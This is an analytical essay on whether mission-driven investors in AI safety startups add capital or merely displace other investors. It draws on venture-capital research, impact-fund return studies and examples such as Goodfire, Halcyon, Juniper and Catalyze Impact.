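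Cumming and MacIntosh (2006), in *Crowding out private equity*, tested whether subsidised venture funds displace private ones, using data from 1977 to 2001. They controlled for the stock market, real interest rates and economic growth, which also affect how much venture money is available. The results were highly consistent with displacement, which seemed strong enough to shrink the total pool, with each subsidised dollar driving away more than one private dollar.

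Adding money can reduce the total available to startups. *The Changing Latitude*, a study of the same funds, suggests this may be partly because the funds had cheap capital and had to invest it quickly. Funds in that position can pay more for shares than a private fund would. A private manager who expects to lose deals, or to win them only at poor prices, may never raise the next fund. If $10 million of subsidised money persuades the backers of a $15 million private fund to stay out, startups have $5 million less.

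Later regressions with data up to 2011, described in Oxford Law Blogs (2016), gave very similar results. Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2008), in *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, also found "suggestive evidence" that government-backed funds in Canada crowded out other investment, though they warned that their data did not allow a definitive verdict on whether the policy did more good than harm. According to Investment Executive, an industry association objected at the time that Cumming and MacIntosh had ignored a study in which labour-sponsored funds outperformed institutional ones over ten years. That study doesn't rule out crowding out, because a fund can earn good returns while displacing other investors.

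The Canadian evidence doesn't come from a controlled experiment, and it applies only partly to AI safety. Mission-driven AI funds are tiny compared with the venture market and their backers get no special tax credit, so they won't shrink the total supply of venture capital. But they could crowd out other investors in a small niche. If four mission-driven funds all have to invest within three years and only five credible startups work on loss of control, the funds will bid against one another, and a general venture firm that was mildly interested in the field may decide that the prices are too high.

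### What a list of investors can show

For a particular AI safety startup, the only public evidence about displacement is usually the list of investors in the funding announcement. For example, *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) lists Lightspeed Venture Partners as the lead investor, joined by Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures, Bluebirds Capital and several angel investors.

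The list shows that a large mainstream firm was willing to lead an interpretability company's first round. The round would probably have closed without Juniper, the mission-driven fund. The announcement doesn't break down the round by investor, but if Juniper put in $500,000, the others would have had to cover another 7% of the round without it. Lightspeed and Menlo both invested again in Goodfire's $50 million Series A, so they could presumably have afforded that.

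But the list would look the same whether Juniper committed first and persuaded Lightspeed to take the company seriously, or Lightspeed agreed on the first day and Juniper asked for the last remaining place. A published list doesn't show the order in which investors committed, and it leaves out those the founders turned away, who are the most likely replacements.

Asymmetric Security uses AI to investigate cyberattacks, and one of its founders has named the theft of AI models as a major security risk. In January 2026, it raised $4.2 million in an "oversubscribed" pre-seed round led by Susa Ventures, with Halcyon Ventures (the mission-driven investor here), Overlook Ventures and some angels, according to Arghire, in *Asymmetric Security Emerges From Stealth With $4.2 Million in Funding*. The oversubscription is another clue that other investors might have taken Halcyon's place.

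"Oversubscribed" naturally suggests that investors offered more than the founders accepted, in which case someone could probably have replaced Halcyon's money within days. But companies also use the word when they enlarge a planned round to fit everyone in. In that case, the founders may have turned no one away, and without Halcyon the round might have been smaller. Demand may also have come only after the first few investors had made the company look attractive.

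Even the investors named vary between lists. VCBacked's database entry, *Asymmetric Security*, lists Seldon Lab among the company's top investors but omits Halcyon. Anyone who estimates displacement from such a database should first check the company's own announcement.

Cole, Jeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Impact Investors Do Differently?*, used co-investment records for a much larger group of 277 impact funds and the 6,066 companies they backed. At least one traditional investor took part in 60% of the rounds that included an impact investor. Cole and colleagues assumed that traditional investors would probably have funded those rounds anyway. After further analyzing who invests with whom, they judged that only about 12% of impact investors were backing companies that traditional investors would not have funded.

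Rittenberg, who reviewed the paper for SSTI, an American organisation that promotes technology-based economic development, thought the co-investment analysis too thin to settle what impact investors add. A traditional investor's presence in a round doesn't prove that it would have invested alone or funded the whole round. An impact fund that invested without traditional partners may also have beaten a traditional investor to the deal. The 12% is therefore a reason for suspicion but a poor estimate of any one fund's additionality. None of this evidence is specific to AI safety, although both Goodfire's seed round and Asymmetric's would fall into the 60%.

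### Does the total matter more than the share?

Some people in impact investing think this is the wrong question. In a response to Brest and Born's article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Audrey Choi of Morgan Stanley argued that solving the world's problems as broadly and quickly as possible matters much more than whether any particular investment is additional. Grants and below-market investments are scarce, whereas pension funds and endowments hold enormous sums. On this view, if a company reduces carbon emissions, it is good for more capital to reach it, whoever supplies the money and whatever their motives.

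Brest and Born replied that Choi seemed to dismiss additionality entirely. They agreed with other critics that measuring it is costly and difficult, but held that an investor who wants impact needs at least a rough estimate. Brest later told ImpactAlpha that the industry is reluctant because much of its growth comes from commercial institutions that want more wealth to manage. That may well be true, but the industry's motives don't show that Choi's argument is wrong.

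Choi is right that the total is what matters in the end, but displacement determines how much each investor adds to it. If 200 mission-driven investors each put $500,000 into AI safety startups, they invest $100 million in total. But if each has an 80% chance of merely replacing another investor, the startups can expect only $20 million more than they would have had otherwise. The 80% might fall if all 200 acted together, since ordinary investors might not be able or willing to supply that much money themselves, and this is a good reason to judge a whole movement of investors differently from one member of it.

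Another of Choi's arguments is harder to answer. Brest and Born doubted that investors who want market returns can add much, because sound businesses should already have access to commercial capital. Choi pointed out that if good deals found funding automatically, there would be no need for a venture capital industry, whose business is finding companies that others have overlooked. An AI safety startup can be one of these companies. The argument works for an investor who finds such a startup before the large venture firms do, but much less well for one who asks for a small allocation in a round Lightspeed is already leading.

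## What accepting worse terms buys

An investor can avoid displacing others by offering a deal that no other investor would. Brest and Born argue that a concessionary investment, which accepts a lower expected return, more risk or a longer wait than an ordinary investor would, adds to a company's funding "virtually by definition". An ordinary investor would have offered the company worse terms or no money. Brest and Born treat the return the concessionary investor gives up as, in effect, a grant.

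The argument holds only if the company can use more capital and no other mission-driven fund would have offered the same favorable terms. Even then, a company with better terms may not do more safety work.

### The forms a concession can take

Debra Schwartz, who ran mission-related lending and investing at the MacArthur Foundation, sorted investors' concessions into price, pledge, position, patience and purpose. A price concession means paying more for shares than other investors would, or lending at a lower interest rate. Price concessions are the easiest for a startup to arrange, since the investor only has to accept a higher valuation cap on a SAFE.

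In a pledge, or guarantee, the investor promises to repay a lender if the startup can't. A company that tests AI models for a government might need a $1 million loan to rent computing power until the government pays. If a bank refuses because the company owns nothing the bank could seize, a mission-driven investor can guarantee the loan. With a 10% chance of default and nothing recovered, the guarantee has an expected cost of $100,000, but the investor pays only if the company defaults. Few startups borrow at the seed stage, so a guarantee mainly suits those with signed contracts.

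An investor in a subordinate position gets paid after the others. If a startup spent its $3 million seed round and then sold for $2 million, investors with equal claims would recover 67 cents on the dollar. If the mission-driven investor's $500,000 ranked behind the other $2.5 million, the others would recover 80 cents and the mission-driven investor nothing. Brest and Born describe a New York fund for affordable housing in which the city and several foundations took the riskier position and guaranteed loans, while Bank of America, JP Morgan Chase and HSBC invested on more or less ordinary terms. Lenders worry about losing their money, so this kind of protection can persuade them to take part. It would do much less to attract venture funds to a seed round, because their returns depend on rare, very large sales.

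A patient investor accepts a lower annual return by waiting longer to sell. If $500,000 grows to $5 million, the investor earns 33% a year over eight years but 21% over twelve. An investor content with 21% could let a hardware-verification company wait for governments to write the rules that would create its market. A less patient one would press the company to sell data protection to banks instead. But an investor who owns 3.33% can't stop the other shareholders from doing so.

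Flexibility of purpose means fitting the investment to the company's needs. For a safety startup, the investor might agree that a fifth of the round will pay for research that the company publishes and can't sell. Of the five forms, this comes closest to buying safety work directly. The other shareholders would bear part of the cost, so they would have to agree too.

### Who receives a price concession

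An investor who puts $500,000 into a startup at a $20 million valuation gets 2.5% of the company, compared with 3.33% at a $15 million valuation. At the $15 million valuation everyone else is getting, the 2.5% stake is worth $375,000, so the investor has in effect given away $125,000.

The company raises $3 million in both cases, so it has no extra money to spend on researchers or computing when the mission-driven investor accepts worse terms. The other investors still get 16.67% for their $2.5 million. The 0.83% that the mission-driven investor gives up, worth $125,000, stays with the people who owned the company before the round, whose share rises from 80% to 80.83%. If the founders hold seven-eighths of the old shares, they gain about $109,000 on paper, and staff and earlier backers gain the rest. Later investors gain nothing, because they will pay whatever they think the shares are worth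 at the time.

The founders could take the concession as cash instead. If they sell the full 3.33% at the $20 million valuation, the investor pays about $667,000, and the company has an extra $167,000, which covers a little more than a month of its costs.

Or the investor could buy 2.5% of the company at the market price for $375,000 and give it a $125,000 grant. Financially, this is identical to paying $500,000 at the $20 million valuation. But a grant agreement normally specifies what the money is for, such as testing three labs' models for loss of control and publishing the results, while a share purchase agreement usually doesn't.

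The gift may also be smaller than it looks, because founders don't treat all investors' money as equal. *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (Hsu, 2004) compared competing offers to the same startups. Founders were three times as likely to accept an offer from a highly reputable venture firm, and those firms paid 10% to 14% less for their shares. MBA Depot describes a software company with four offers that turned down a $20 million valuation and took one of $12.5 million. According to a Knowledge at Wharton article of the same title as Hsu's paper, founders also want the firm's reputation and its contacts with customers, suppliers and bankers.

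If the $15 million price reflects a 12% discount for a famous firm, an investor with fewer contacts would have to offer about $17 million to be equally attractive. At that price the 2.5% stake is worth $426,000, and the gift shrinks from $125,000 to $74,000. The other $51,000 only compensates the startup for having a less useful shareholder.

### When a subsidy changes what the company does

Accepting a smaller stake for the same money leads to extra safety work only if it changes someone's decision. An ordinary investor might offer $500,000 at an $18 million valuation on condition that the startup drops its unprofitable tests. A mission-driven investor who offers a $20 million valuation without that condition may save the tests. A larger share of the company might also persuade a founder to stay rather than take a job at an AI lab, though 0.83% of a young startup is a weak incentive.

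Some evidence suggests that founders' shares affect how well startups do in general. Gorbenko, Korteweg and a co-author (2018) modelled startups' first financing rounds and estimated how the split of shares affects the chance of success. They found that in virtually all deals, the venture investors took more than the share that would maximise the startup's value. Leaving founders with a larger share could therefore help the company, but it helps safety only if a more successful company does more safety work.

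In *Impact IRR*, Soliman (2026) sets two conditions for using below-market money. It should persuade market-rate investors to commit when they otherwise wouldn't, and it should come with criteria that secure the intended result. A generous SAFE meets neither condition if the round was going to fill anyway.

In *Investing for Impact*, Chowdhry, Davies and Waters (2018) worked out what form the subsidy should take. They start with a business that has large social benefits but returns slightly too low for ordinary investors. The cheapest remedy is a grant that just covers the shortfall, which matters because mission money is scarce. If ordinary investors would pay only $2.6 million for shares that the founders need to sell for $3 million, a grant of $400,000 closes the gap. A mission-driven investor who funded the whole round would tie up more than seven times as much.

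The grant works only if the owners can credibly promise to keep to the plan. Once they have the money, they may find it more profitable to drop the part of the plan that attracted the grant. In the model, as described in Zhang's (2025) lecture slides, effort spent on profit reduces the effort left for the social goal, and effort has diminishing returns on both. If the owners can't commit, Chowdhry and colleagues propose that the mission-driven investor pay a premium for a claim on the company's profits, so that the owners have less to gain from chasing profit.

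The size of the founders' stake can affect whether a startup keeps its safety tests. As a simplified example, suppose that dropping the tests to build an ordinary security product would add $10 million to the company's value, and that the founders would give up as much as $6 million to keep them. Founders who own 80% would drop the tests because they would gain $8 million, while founders who own 50% would keep them because they would gain only $5 million. By this logic, a price concession alone gives the founders slightly more reason to drop the tests, because it leaves them with 80.83% of the company instead of 80%.

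Large stakes use up a lot of scarce mission money, so Chowdhry and colleagues recommend them only where the social value is high. In the published version (2019), they add that the most valuable projects may do best as pure nonprofits.

Chowdhry and colleagues also propose tying payments to results. In 2014, Massachusetts raised $12 million from Goldman Sachs and others for a programme to keep young men from reoffending, and promised up to $16 million if reconviction rates fell far enough. They propose that mission-driven investors hold the opposite contract, called a social impact guarantee, which pays them more if the goal is missed. For example, a safety startup could agree to repay $200,000 of a $500,000 investment unless it tests three leading models for loss of control within two years. But the startup could easily meet that condition with weak tests, and nobody has a good measure of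 how much a strong test reduces the risk. Chowdhry and colleagues acknowledge that such contracts are still rare in commercial companies.

### Must the investor lose money?

In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, Oehmke and Opp (2024) conclude that investors have to take a financial loss to change a company's choices. In their model, an entrepreneur chooses between a dirty technology and a cleaner, less profitable one, and profit-seeking investors compete to finance either. A fund that seeks only to own clean companies breaks even but doesn't change which technology the entrepreneur chooses.

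A fund that counts the harm a company would do without its money is willing to pay the entrepreneur to switch. Ordinary investors only just break even in this market, so a fund that offers better terms must lose money. In the simplest case, its loss equals the profit the entrepreneur gives up by switching.

Oehmke and Opp find that if the company is also short of capital, the subsidy should let its clean business grow beyond the size that ordinary investors would finance. For a safety startup, that means hiring two more researchers for loss-of-control tests rather than giving the founders a bonus. This is a good reason to prefer the extra $167,000 in cash to the extra 0.83% in ownership.

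They also derive a way to rank companies, the social profitability index. If the entrepreneur cares only about profit and the fund counts all the harm, it is:

*index = (harm avoided − profit given up) ÷ capital the fund must put in*

A company that would avoid $10 million of harm, give up $1 million in profit and need $3 million from the fund scores 3 ($9 million of net benefit divided by $3 million of funding). A smaller one that would avoid $4 million of harm, give up $200,000 in profit and need $1 million scores 3.8, so it should come first. A company that would have done its safety work anyway scores zero, however valuable the work is.

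The theory also explains why few people volunteer to take the loss. Investors who care only about harm to themselves leave the cost to others. If giving up $1 million of profit prevents $10 million of harm, such an investor contributes only if they would suffer at least a tenth of that harm. No single investor would suffer a tenth of the harm from a global AI catastrophe. Oehmke and Opp expect the money to come instead from people who coordinate, from governments, or from people who get satisfaction from having done their part.

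The model was built to analyze polluting companies, although an appendix covers companies that create benefits. More importantly, it assumes that profit-seeking investors have plenty of money and are well informed. That is reasonable for agent security today, but much less so for loss-of-control testing, where a company may lack money simply because few investors have looked at it.

### What investors give up in practice

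If Oehmke and Opp are right, funds that make a difference should earn less than ordinary ones. In *Impact investing*, Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021) compared 159 impact funds with 4,500 traditional venture and growth funds started between 1995 and 2014. They counted a fund as an impact fund only if it stated both a social and a financial aim.

Among the funds for which Barber and colleagues had figures, the average impact fund returned 3.7% a year and the average traditional fund 11.6%. The medians were much closer, at 6.4% and 7.4%, because a few traditional funds made enormous returns in the dot-com boom and pulled up the traditional average. After controlling for the year a fund started, its size, its place in the manager's series of funds, its industry and its region, they estimated the gap at 4.7 percentage points.

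A low realised return does not prove that anyone chose to accept it. Managers can be unlucky or bad at picking companies, and some funds never disclose their results. Barber and colleagues had annual returns for only 76 of the 159 impact funds. Returns also depend on the industry and region a fund invests in. Before they controlled for both, the gap was 9.9 points.

Barber and colleagues therefore also studied what investors did before the results were known. They predicted each fund's return from information available when it was raising money, mainly its manager's record. Then they looked at which funds about 3,500 investors picked from those on offer, in more than three million possible pairings of investor and fund. Investors preferred higher predicted returns, but they also preferred impact funds, and the ratio of the two preferences shows how much predicted return they would give up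 for impact. The same method can estimate what homebuyers will pay for a porch from the houses they choose.

In one version, the average investor was indifferent between an impact fund expected to rank at the 41st percentile and a traditional fund expected to rank at the 59th, which is equivalent to giving up 3.7 percentage points of return a year. A second version, which allowed different types of investor to have different expectations, gave 2.5 points.

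At the traditional funds' average return of 11.6% a year, $500,000 would grow to about $1.5 million in ten years. Giving up 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points a year would leave the investor with $300,000 to $430,000 less, which is worth roughly $100,000 to $140,000 today, discounted at the same rate. So the hypothetical $125,000 gift is about what the investors in this sample were willing to give up.

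Development organisations, public pension funds, banks and insurers accepted the largest sacrifices, though not all of them did so out of generosity. American banks, for example, have a legal incentive to invest in poor communities. Private pensions, endowments and wealth managers sacrificed almost nothing.

Jeffers, Lyu and Posenau (2022), in *The Risk and Return of Impact Investing Funds*, asked whether impact funds still look worse after allowing for risk. They used the dates and amounts of payments into and out of 94 impact funds from 1999 to 2017, excluding funds that openly aimed for below-market returns. They compared these funds with American venture funds and with private funds matched on type, starting year and size.

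| Type of fund | Value returned per $1, compared with the stock market | Loss per $1 after adjusting for market risk |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | $0.75 | $0.45 |
| Venture capital | $0.88 | $0.44 |
| Matched private funds | $0.96 | $0.31 |

The first column of figures is calculated as if every fund rose and fell exactly in line with the stock market. Venture funds swing more than the market, so they should have earned more than the market while share prices were rising. Impact funds swung less than venture funds, so their expected returns were lower. Once Jeffers and colleagues adjusted for this, the venture funds' lead almost disappeared. The matched funds still look better in the table, but in a direct comparison weighted by fund size, their difference from impact funds was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

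Whether venture funds or impact funds did better depends on how the funds are weighted. Weighted by size, venture funds did 15 cents per dollar worse than impact funds. They did 2 cents better in an earlier draft (2021) when every fund was counted equally. Alternative Credit Investor's *Private market impact fund performance akin to venture capital* (2024) reports the published result as parity, which is fair only after adjusting for risk.

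The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Barber and colleagues included funds willing to accept lower returns, while Jeffers and colleagues excluded them. Barber and colleagues found that returns were about equally spread out in both groups after 2000, but without cash flows they couldn't measure how closely the funds followed the stock market. Jeffers and colleagues' sample may favor successful funds, since about half the funds in it had volunteered their own accounts.

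Neither sample is much like AI safety investing. Of the impact funds that Barber and colleagues studied, 43% aimed to reduce poverty and only 6% focused on information technology, compared with 45% of traditional funds. The value of AI startups probably moves closely with AI share prices, so there is little reason to expect the low market risk that Jeffers and colleagues found in their sample.

A fund's low return also doesn't show that it helped any company. The same 4.7-point gap could arise because the fund overpaid for shares, which benefits founders, or because it backed companies no other investor would fund, which gives them capital. It could also arise because the fund chose badly and lost its backers' money without helping anyone in particular.

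### Do subsidies protect weak companies?

Brest and Born warn that subsidies can hide a company's inefficiency and crowd out healthy competition. A startup with patient, mission-driven investors could sell a mediocre monitor below cost. If a better rival's only customers are six labs paying $500,000 each, losing two of them to the cheaper product would cut its revenue from $3 million to $2 million. The rival may then fail to raise a Series A and shut down, while the subsidy keeps the worse company in business.

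Brest and Born think subsidies for microfinance, which provides small loans to poor people, have done both good and harm. Grants and cheap loans helped prove that the idea worked, and ordinary investors took over in some places. When the Mexican lender Compartamos first sold shares to the public in 2007, demand far exceeded supply. Brest and Born see this handover to ordinary investors as the ideal way for a concession to end, but add that lenders may compromise their social mission as they become more attractive to investors.

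Losing money does not prove that a company is badly run, since many of those who benefit from a safety product never pay for it. A single gift of $125,000 covers less than a month of the invented startup's spending, so the greater danger is that a mission-driven investor will join one bridge round after another because closing the company would feel like abandoning the cause.

The small grant that Chowdhry and colleagues recommend offers some protection against backing a weak company, because ordinary investors still put in most of the money and have a strong incentive to turn such a company down. This doesn't help where ordinary investors won't invest. A funder could then pay for results instead, for example by offering $300,000 to any company whose monitor catches a set of planted failures, so that the better rival can win the money. But a new startup needs money to build its monitor, and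 the prize would arrive only after the monitor had passed the test.

The return studies can't show how often subsidies protect weak companies. In Barber and colleagues' ranking, the average impact fund was at the 34th percentile. That could be because such funds keep weak companies alive, or because they back good ones whose benefits nobody pays for.

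## How investors seeking full returns can still make a difference

Many mission-driven investors don't want to give up any return. But if a startup offers as good a return as any other, why hasn't a mainstream investor already taken the deal? This question is behind Brest and Born's doubts about investors who want market returns.

An investor seeking full returns may still make a difference by seeing what others miss. Brest and Born call this "perspicacity" and add it to Schwartz's five kinds of concession. A specialist in a small market may recognise a good company that everyone else has turned down, expect a full return from it, and still increase the funding it receives.

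An investor who funds a startup that everyone else refused has either found a bargain or made a concession by accepting a bad deal, and may not learn which for ten years. Extra research costs can also be a hidden concession. Suppose a fund spends $60,000 of staff time studying a startup before investing $500,000, while an ordinary investor would have spent $20,000. The extra $40,000 is 8% of the investment, so the fund is in effect paying about 8% more for its shares.

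### Why mainstream investors might miss a good deal

Brest and Born list several frictions that can keep ordinary investors away from a sound company. Weak legal systems and a lack of buyers for shares, both common in developing countries, hardly matter to a startup in San Francisco or London. Poor information, unjustified scepticism, rigid fund rules and small deal sizes could matter more.

A venture firm in San Francisco will usually hear about an AI safety startup across town. It is harder to judge whether the startup's technology works, and a specialist's information is most likely to be better there.

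Scepticism is easier to overcome. Mike McCormick, who founded Halcyon, says in The Delphi Podcast's *Mike McCormick* that most venture capitalists are unsure whether "AI safety" interests them. But he says large firms are keen when he asks about tools that make models easier to steer, or insurance for companies that use AI agents. He almost never uses the phrase "AI safety". If the name is the main obstacle, an investor who isn't put off by it has an advantage only until the founder describes the company differently.

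McCormick used to be a partner at GPV, a large venture firm, where he had to convince an investment committee before he could back a company. He found that unusual ideas could be hard to get approved, though he recalls only a few proposals that may have met resistance. Committees also stop bad investments, and mission-driven funds have their own restrictions. Juniper, for example, can't back a promising biosecurity company that has nothing to do with AI assurance.

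Small deals put off large funds because vetting a company costs about the same whatever the size of the investment. A $50,000 review would add 10% to the cost of a $500,000 investment, but only 1.25% to the cost of a $4 million investment, the size made by the $100 million fund in the earlier example. Juniper's co-founder Nick Fitz typically invests $500,000, with a range of $100,000 to $1.5 million, according to NFX's *Investing Profile*. But the average pre-seed contract is even smaller, so plenty of investors write small cheques, though fewer of them can judge a new method for detecting deceptive models.

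### Four possible advantages

Mission-driven investors most often point to their technical judgement, and interpretability is the obvious area in which to test it. If they understood the field better than mainstream funds, they should have backed companies that those funds refused. But Lightspeed, a mainstream fund, led Goodfire's seed round, and Deng reported that one of its partners called interpretability "a crucial building block in AI" at the time. Goodfire's chief scientist had founded DeepMind's interpretability team, so even an investor who knew little about the subject could rely on that record.

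Better evidence would be a company that had no famous scientists and that several mainstream funds examined and rejected for reasons that later proved wrong. A fund that claims good judgement should also write down its predictions for every startup it considers, including those it turns down, because one lucky success among only a dozen investments can easily look like skill.

Mainstream funds can catch up with specialist investors by hiring a researcher, or by paying one to read a pitch. They can also judge a startup by its customers. When Sequoia Capital explained its investment in Irregular, it stressed the startup's close work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If three leading labs use a company's tests, an investor doesn't need to understand them very well. A specialist's judgement is therefore most useful for work that the labs aren't buying yet.

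An investor may also expect AI to advance faster than other investors do, and so expect customers to arrive sooner. Suppose a company will certainly sell for $40 million once the labs need its product, and investors want 20% a year. The company is worth about $11 million today if the sale is seven years away, and about $23 million if it is three years away. At a price of $15 million, an investor who expects to wait seven years refuses, while one who expects to wait three years anticipates an annual return of 39% (ignoring dilution). But if the sale takes seven years, the optimist earns only 15% a year and has made a concession by mistake.

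Dated forecasts would show whether such an investor knew better than other investors. McCormick left his venture firm in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, because he thought AI would reshape society while most of Silicon Valley was still thinking about better business software. Few investors believed that then, and one who did could have seen a neglected company as underpriced. Once mainstream investors share the belief, they raise their offers and the company is no longer underpriced.

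Specialist investors may have a more lasting advantage in writing small first cheques to researchers who have never run a company. An ordinary investor looks for a business record, but a specialist may have read the researcher's papers and know their former colleagues. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety seed funding network* invites investors who can put in as little as $20,000 a year, and the startups that pitch to them have typically never received investment before. To show that the advantage is real, a specialist would need evidence that other investors had turned the companies down and that the companies later did about as well as ordinary startups. This help matters more for a capable researcher from a lesser-known university than for researchers from famous labs, who don't need it because mainstream funds compete for them.

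A quick decision helps only if waiting would have changed the outcome. If a researcher has to accept or decline a job at an AI lab by Friday, a promise of $100,000 on Wednesday could decide whether the startup exists. If a mainstream fund would have agreed three weeks later and the founder could have waited, the investor has only saved the founder three weeks. The dates of other offers would show which case applied. Speed is also less of an advantage in a boom, when ordinary funds decide quickly too.

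Juniper's second fund suggests that its early bets on AI assurance are gaining acceptance. DNV worked with Juniper for six months before committing its $2.5 million, and its venture director called AI assurance "essential to unlocking AI's full potential" in settings where failures are dangerous. Besides Apollo, the fund's first investments were Alien Labs, which verifies the identity of people and AI agents, and Workshop Labs, which builds private AI systems for organisations with sensitive data. Both companies could sell to customers who don't care about catastrophic risk.

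One industrial company's $2.5 million is a small sign of commercial interest. If that interest grew, Juniper's existing shares would become more valuable, but its next investment would be more likely to displace somebody else's. Juniper's knowledge is most useful to new companies in the years when Juniper is right and few others agree.

### Help other than money

Investors can also help a company find staff, customers and directors. Halcyon, for example, wants a research fellow to match thousands of contacts with its portfolio companies, according to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. For the invented startup with only six possible customers, an introduction that wins one lab's business brings in $500,000 a year, as much as the mission-driven investor's entire investment.

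The effect of such help is hard to measure because good investors also pick good companies. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, avoided this problem by studying new airline routes. For example, Delta began direct flights between Boston and Salt Lake City in 1988. Flagship Ventures, near Boston, had already invested in Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City. The new flight made visits easier but could not have affected Flagship's earlier decision to invest. Bernstein and colleagues compared companies like Anesta, after a new route opened, with companies whose investors' journey had not changed. They also adjusted for local booms at both ends of the route.

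The data cover 22,986 American companies between 1977 and 2006. New routes shortened the round trip for 1,131 pairs of investor and company by an average of about two hours. Patents at those companies rose by 3.1% and citations per patent by 5.8%. Their chance of going public in a given year rose by about one percentage point, and their chance of either going public or being sold for over $25 million by about 1.4 points. Most of the effects appeared one to two years after the route opened.

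Bernstein and colleagues couldn't observe visits directly, so they surveyed venture capitalists. Of the 306 who replied, 83% agreed that a direct flight would make them visit a company more often. Only 14.5% of those surveyed replied, but the result supports the explanation that investors' attention caused the improvement.

This is strong evidence that involved investors make companies more successful, but a mission-driven investor with a 3.33% stake can't claim the full benefit. The gains came mainly when lead investors, who usually do most of the work with a company, had shorter journeys. The study also compares more and less attention from the same investor, so it doesn't show whether a mission-driven investor would help more than the one it displaced. A company that files more patents and sells for a higher price also isn't necessarily doing more for safety.

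*Impact Investing and Worker Outcomes* (Lerner, Lithell and Phillips, 2023) uses confidential census records to compare the social results of 700 American companies backed by impact investors with those of 2,000 similar companies backed by ordinary venture or growth funds, and 4,600 that had neither kind of investor.

The impact-backed companies were already different before the investment. For example, 31% operated in disadvantaged areas, compared with 18% of the venture-backed companies. Black or Hispanic people made up 22% of workers at impact-backed companies just before the investment and 20% at venture-backed ones. Among people hired in the following year, the figures were 27% and 19%. Employment and workers' earnings grew more slowly at impact-backed companies than at venture-backed ones, but pay rises at impact-backed companies favoured minority and rank-and-file workers more.

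The wider gap in hiring may mean that impact investors changed whom the companies hired. But the founders may have planned to hire those people anyway, which could be why impact investors chose their companies. Lerner and colleagues argue only that the investors did more than put a social label on ordinary deals. They explicitly don't claim that the investors caused the changes.

A safety-minded fund can probably also find founders who care about safety, but there is no comparable evidence that it makes founders care more. Influencing them may be harder than influencing hiring, because an investor can count new employees much more easily than it can judge how good a test for loss of control is.

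### Before the company exists

Investors probably have the best chance of changing which companies exist if they get involved before a company is founded. Halcyon began as a nonprofit and later added a venture fund. It looks for people who have run large companies or held senior posts in government or academia, and helps them move into AI safety and security. By McCormick's count, it had started 16 companies and nonprofits within two years. Some recruits get a grant to leave their jobs, but most don't, because they already have enough money. McCormick thinks they mainly want introductions and a group of peers they respect.

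His main example is Goodfire. Eric Ho was running RippleMatch, a recruiting company, and had become worried about advanced AI. Halcyon offered career-transition grants to Ho and a colleague, and both left the company. They met leading AI researchers at a Halcyon retreat, settled on interpretability, and founded Goodfire.

Another investor, Work-Bench, was involved from the start. Its *Goodfire raises $150M Series B to advance the frontier of AI interpretability* says the firm had known Ho for more than eight years and had backed RippleMatch. In Goodfire's earliest days, one of Work-Bench's staff was sketching ideas with Ho on a whiteboard. A successful founder with an investor like that would quite likely have started another company without Halcyon. But the discussions covered interpretability, AI infrastructure and agents, so without the retreat Ho might have built ordinary infrastructure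 software. Halcyon may have affected what the company does more than whether Ho founded one.

The AI Underwriting Company, which helps businesses insure against failures of AI agents, is a similar case. Its founder received a Halcyon grant but was already exploring insurance, so the grant may mainly have saved time.

About a quarter to a third of the fund's investments had come through this route when McCormick gave the interview. For the others, Halcyon faces the same risk of displacement as any investor. Its nonprofit also does work that a venture firm would normally pay its own staff to do, such as building relationships with labs and potential customers, so if the fund earns a full return, donors will have covered some of the cost of earning it.

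Early grants could still be a cheap way to change which companies exist. Suppose each $100,000 grant has a 10% chance of producing a company that nobody would otherwise have founded. Ten grants, costing $1 million, would produce one extra company on average. If a $500,000 seed investment has a 2% chance of saving a company from failure, it would take 50 investments, or $25 million, to save one on average. The investor may get that money back, though, while the donor won't. Both percentages are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of either.

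### Catalyze Impact's incubator

Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit that incubates AI safety organisations, argues that the main shortage is of founders rather than funding. It has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, finding another capable founder matters more than finding another investor.

Catalyze Impact's first programme, described in its *AI safety incubation program applications open*, brought together people with technical and business skills. They spent about two months on online trial projects to see who worked well together. The teams that continued then met in London to build their organisations, with help from mentors and introductions to funders. Juniper offers similar support on a smaller scale, mentoring potential founders for one or two hours a week, according to MATS's *Juniper Ventures*.

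Catalyze received more than 200 applications and reports incubating 11 organisations. Participants said that the programme either made it possible to found their organisation or sped up their progress by an average of 11 months. If an organisation would otherwise have started 11 months later, Catalyze has added 11 months of work, which is valuable but much less than a whole new organisation. Participants were also guessing, shortly after receiving help, what they would have done without it. Catalyze could test the claim by checking how many narrowly rejected applicants founded something within a year.

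Some founders credit Catalyze with more than speed. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program* quotes Ronak Mehta, a co-founder of Coordinal Research: "I cannot imagine a scenario where Coordinal would exist without Catalyze". But in Catalyze Impact's list of the 11 organisations, Mehta and the other co-founder, Jacques Thibodeau, have separate projects, both meant to automate AI safety research. Coordinal may well owe its existence to the programme, which included co-founder matching, but without the programme the field might have had two smaller attempts at much the same work.

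The list also includes TamperSec, which makes devices to detect tampering with AI hardware. Its founder had worked on it full-time since September 2024, before the programme began in November, and had support from three other organisations. TamperSec would have existed without Catalyze, though the help may have improved it.

Before the pilot, Catalyze Impact aimed for at least 30% of the organisations to each raise more than $1 million within a year. In its results, it highlighted three early successes, which had raised about $190,000, $110,000 and $15,000 from its own circle of donors. According to a copy of its website, most of the roughly 15 organisations it has incubated have now raised six or seven figures, though six figures would fall short of the target. In any case, money from an incubator's own donors is weak evidence that a project is useful.

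New founders also give up other work. Catalyze recognises that its programme may take talented people away from something better. If a researcher leaves a strong safety team to start a weak company, the field may be worse off. Ho left a recruiting company, so AI safety lost very little. This is a good argument for Halcyon's focus on experienced people from outside the field, as long as they learn enough about it to choose useful projects.

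### Why early influence weakens

An early investor's share of the company, and usually its influence, shrinks with each new round. In the invented startup, the investor's share falls from 3.33% to 2.67% after the Series A, then to about 2% if Series B investors buy 15% of the company and Series C investors buy 10%. To keep its 3.33% in a Series A of the median size, $17.4 million, the investor would have to buy $580,000 of the new shares, more than it invested at the start.

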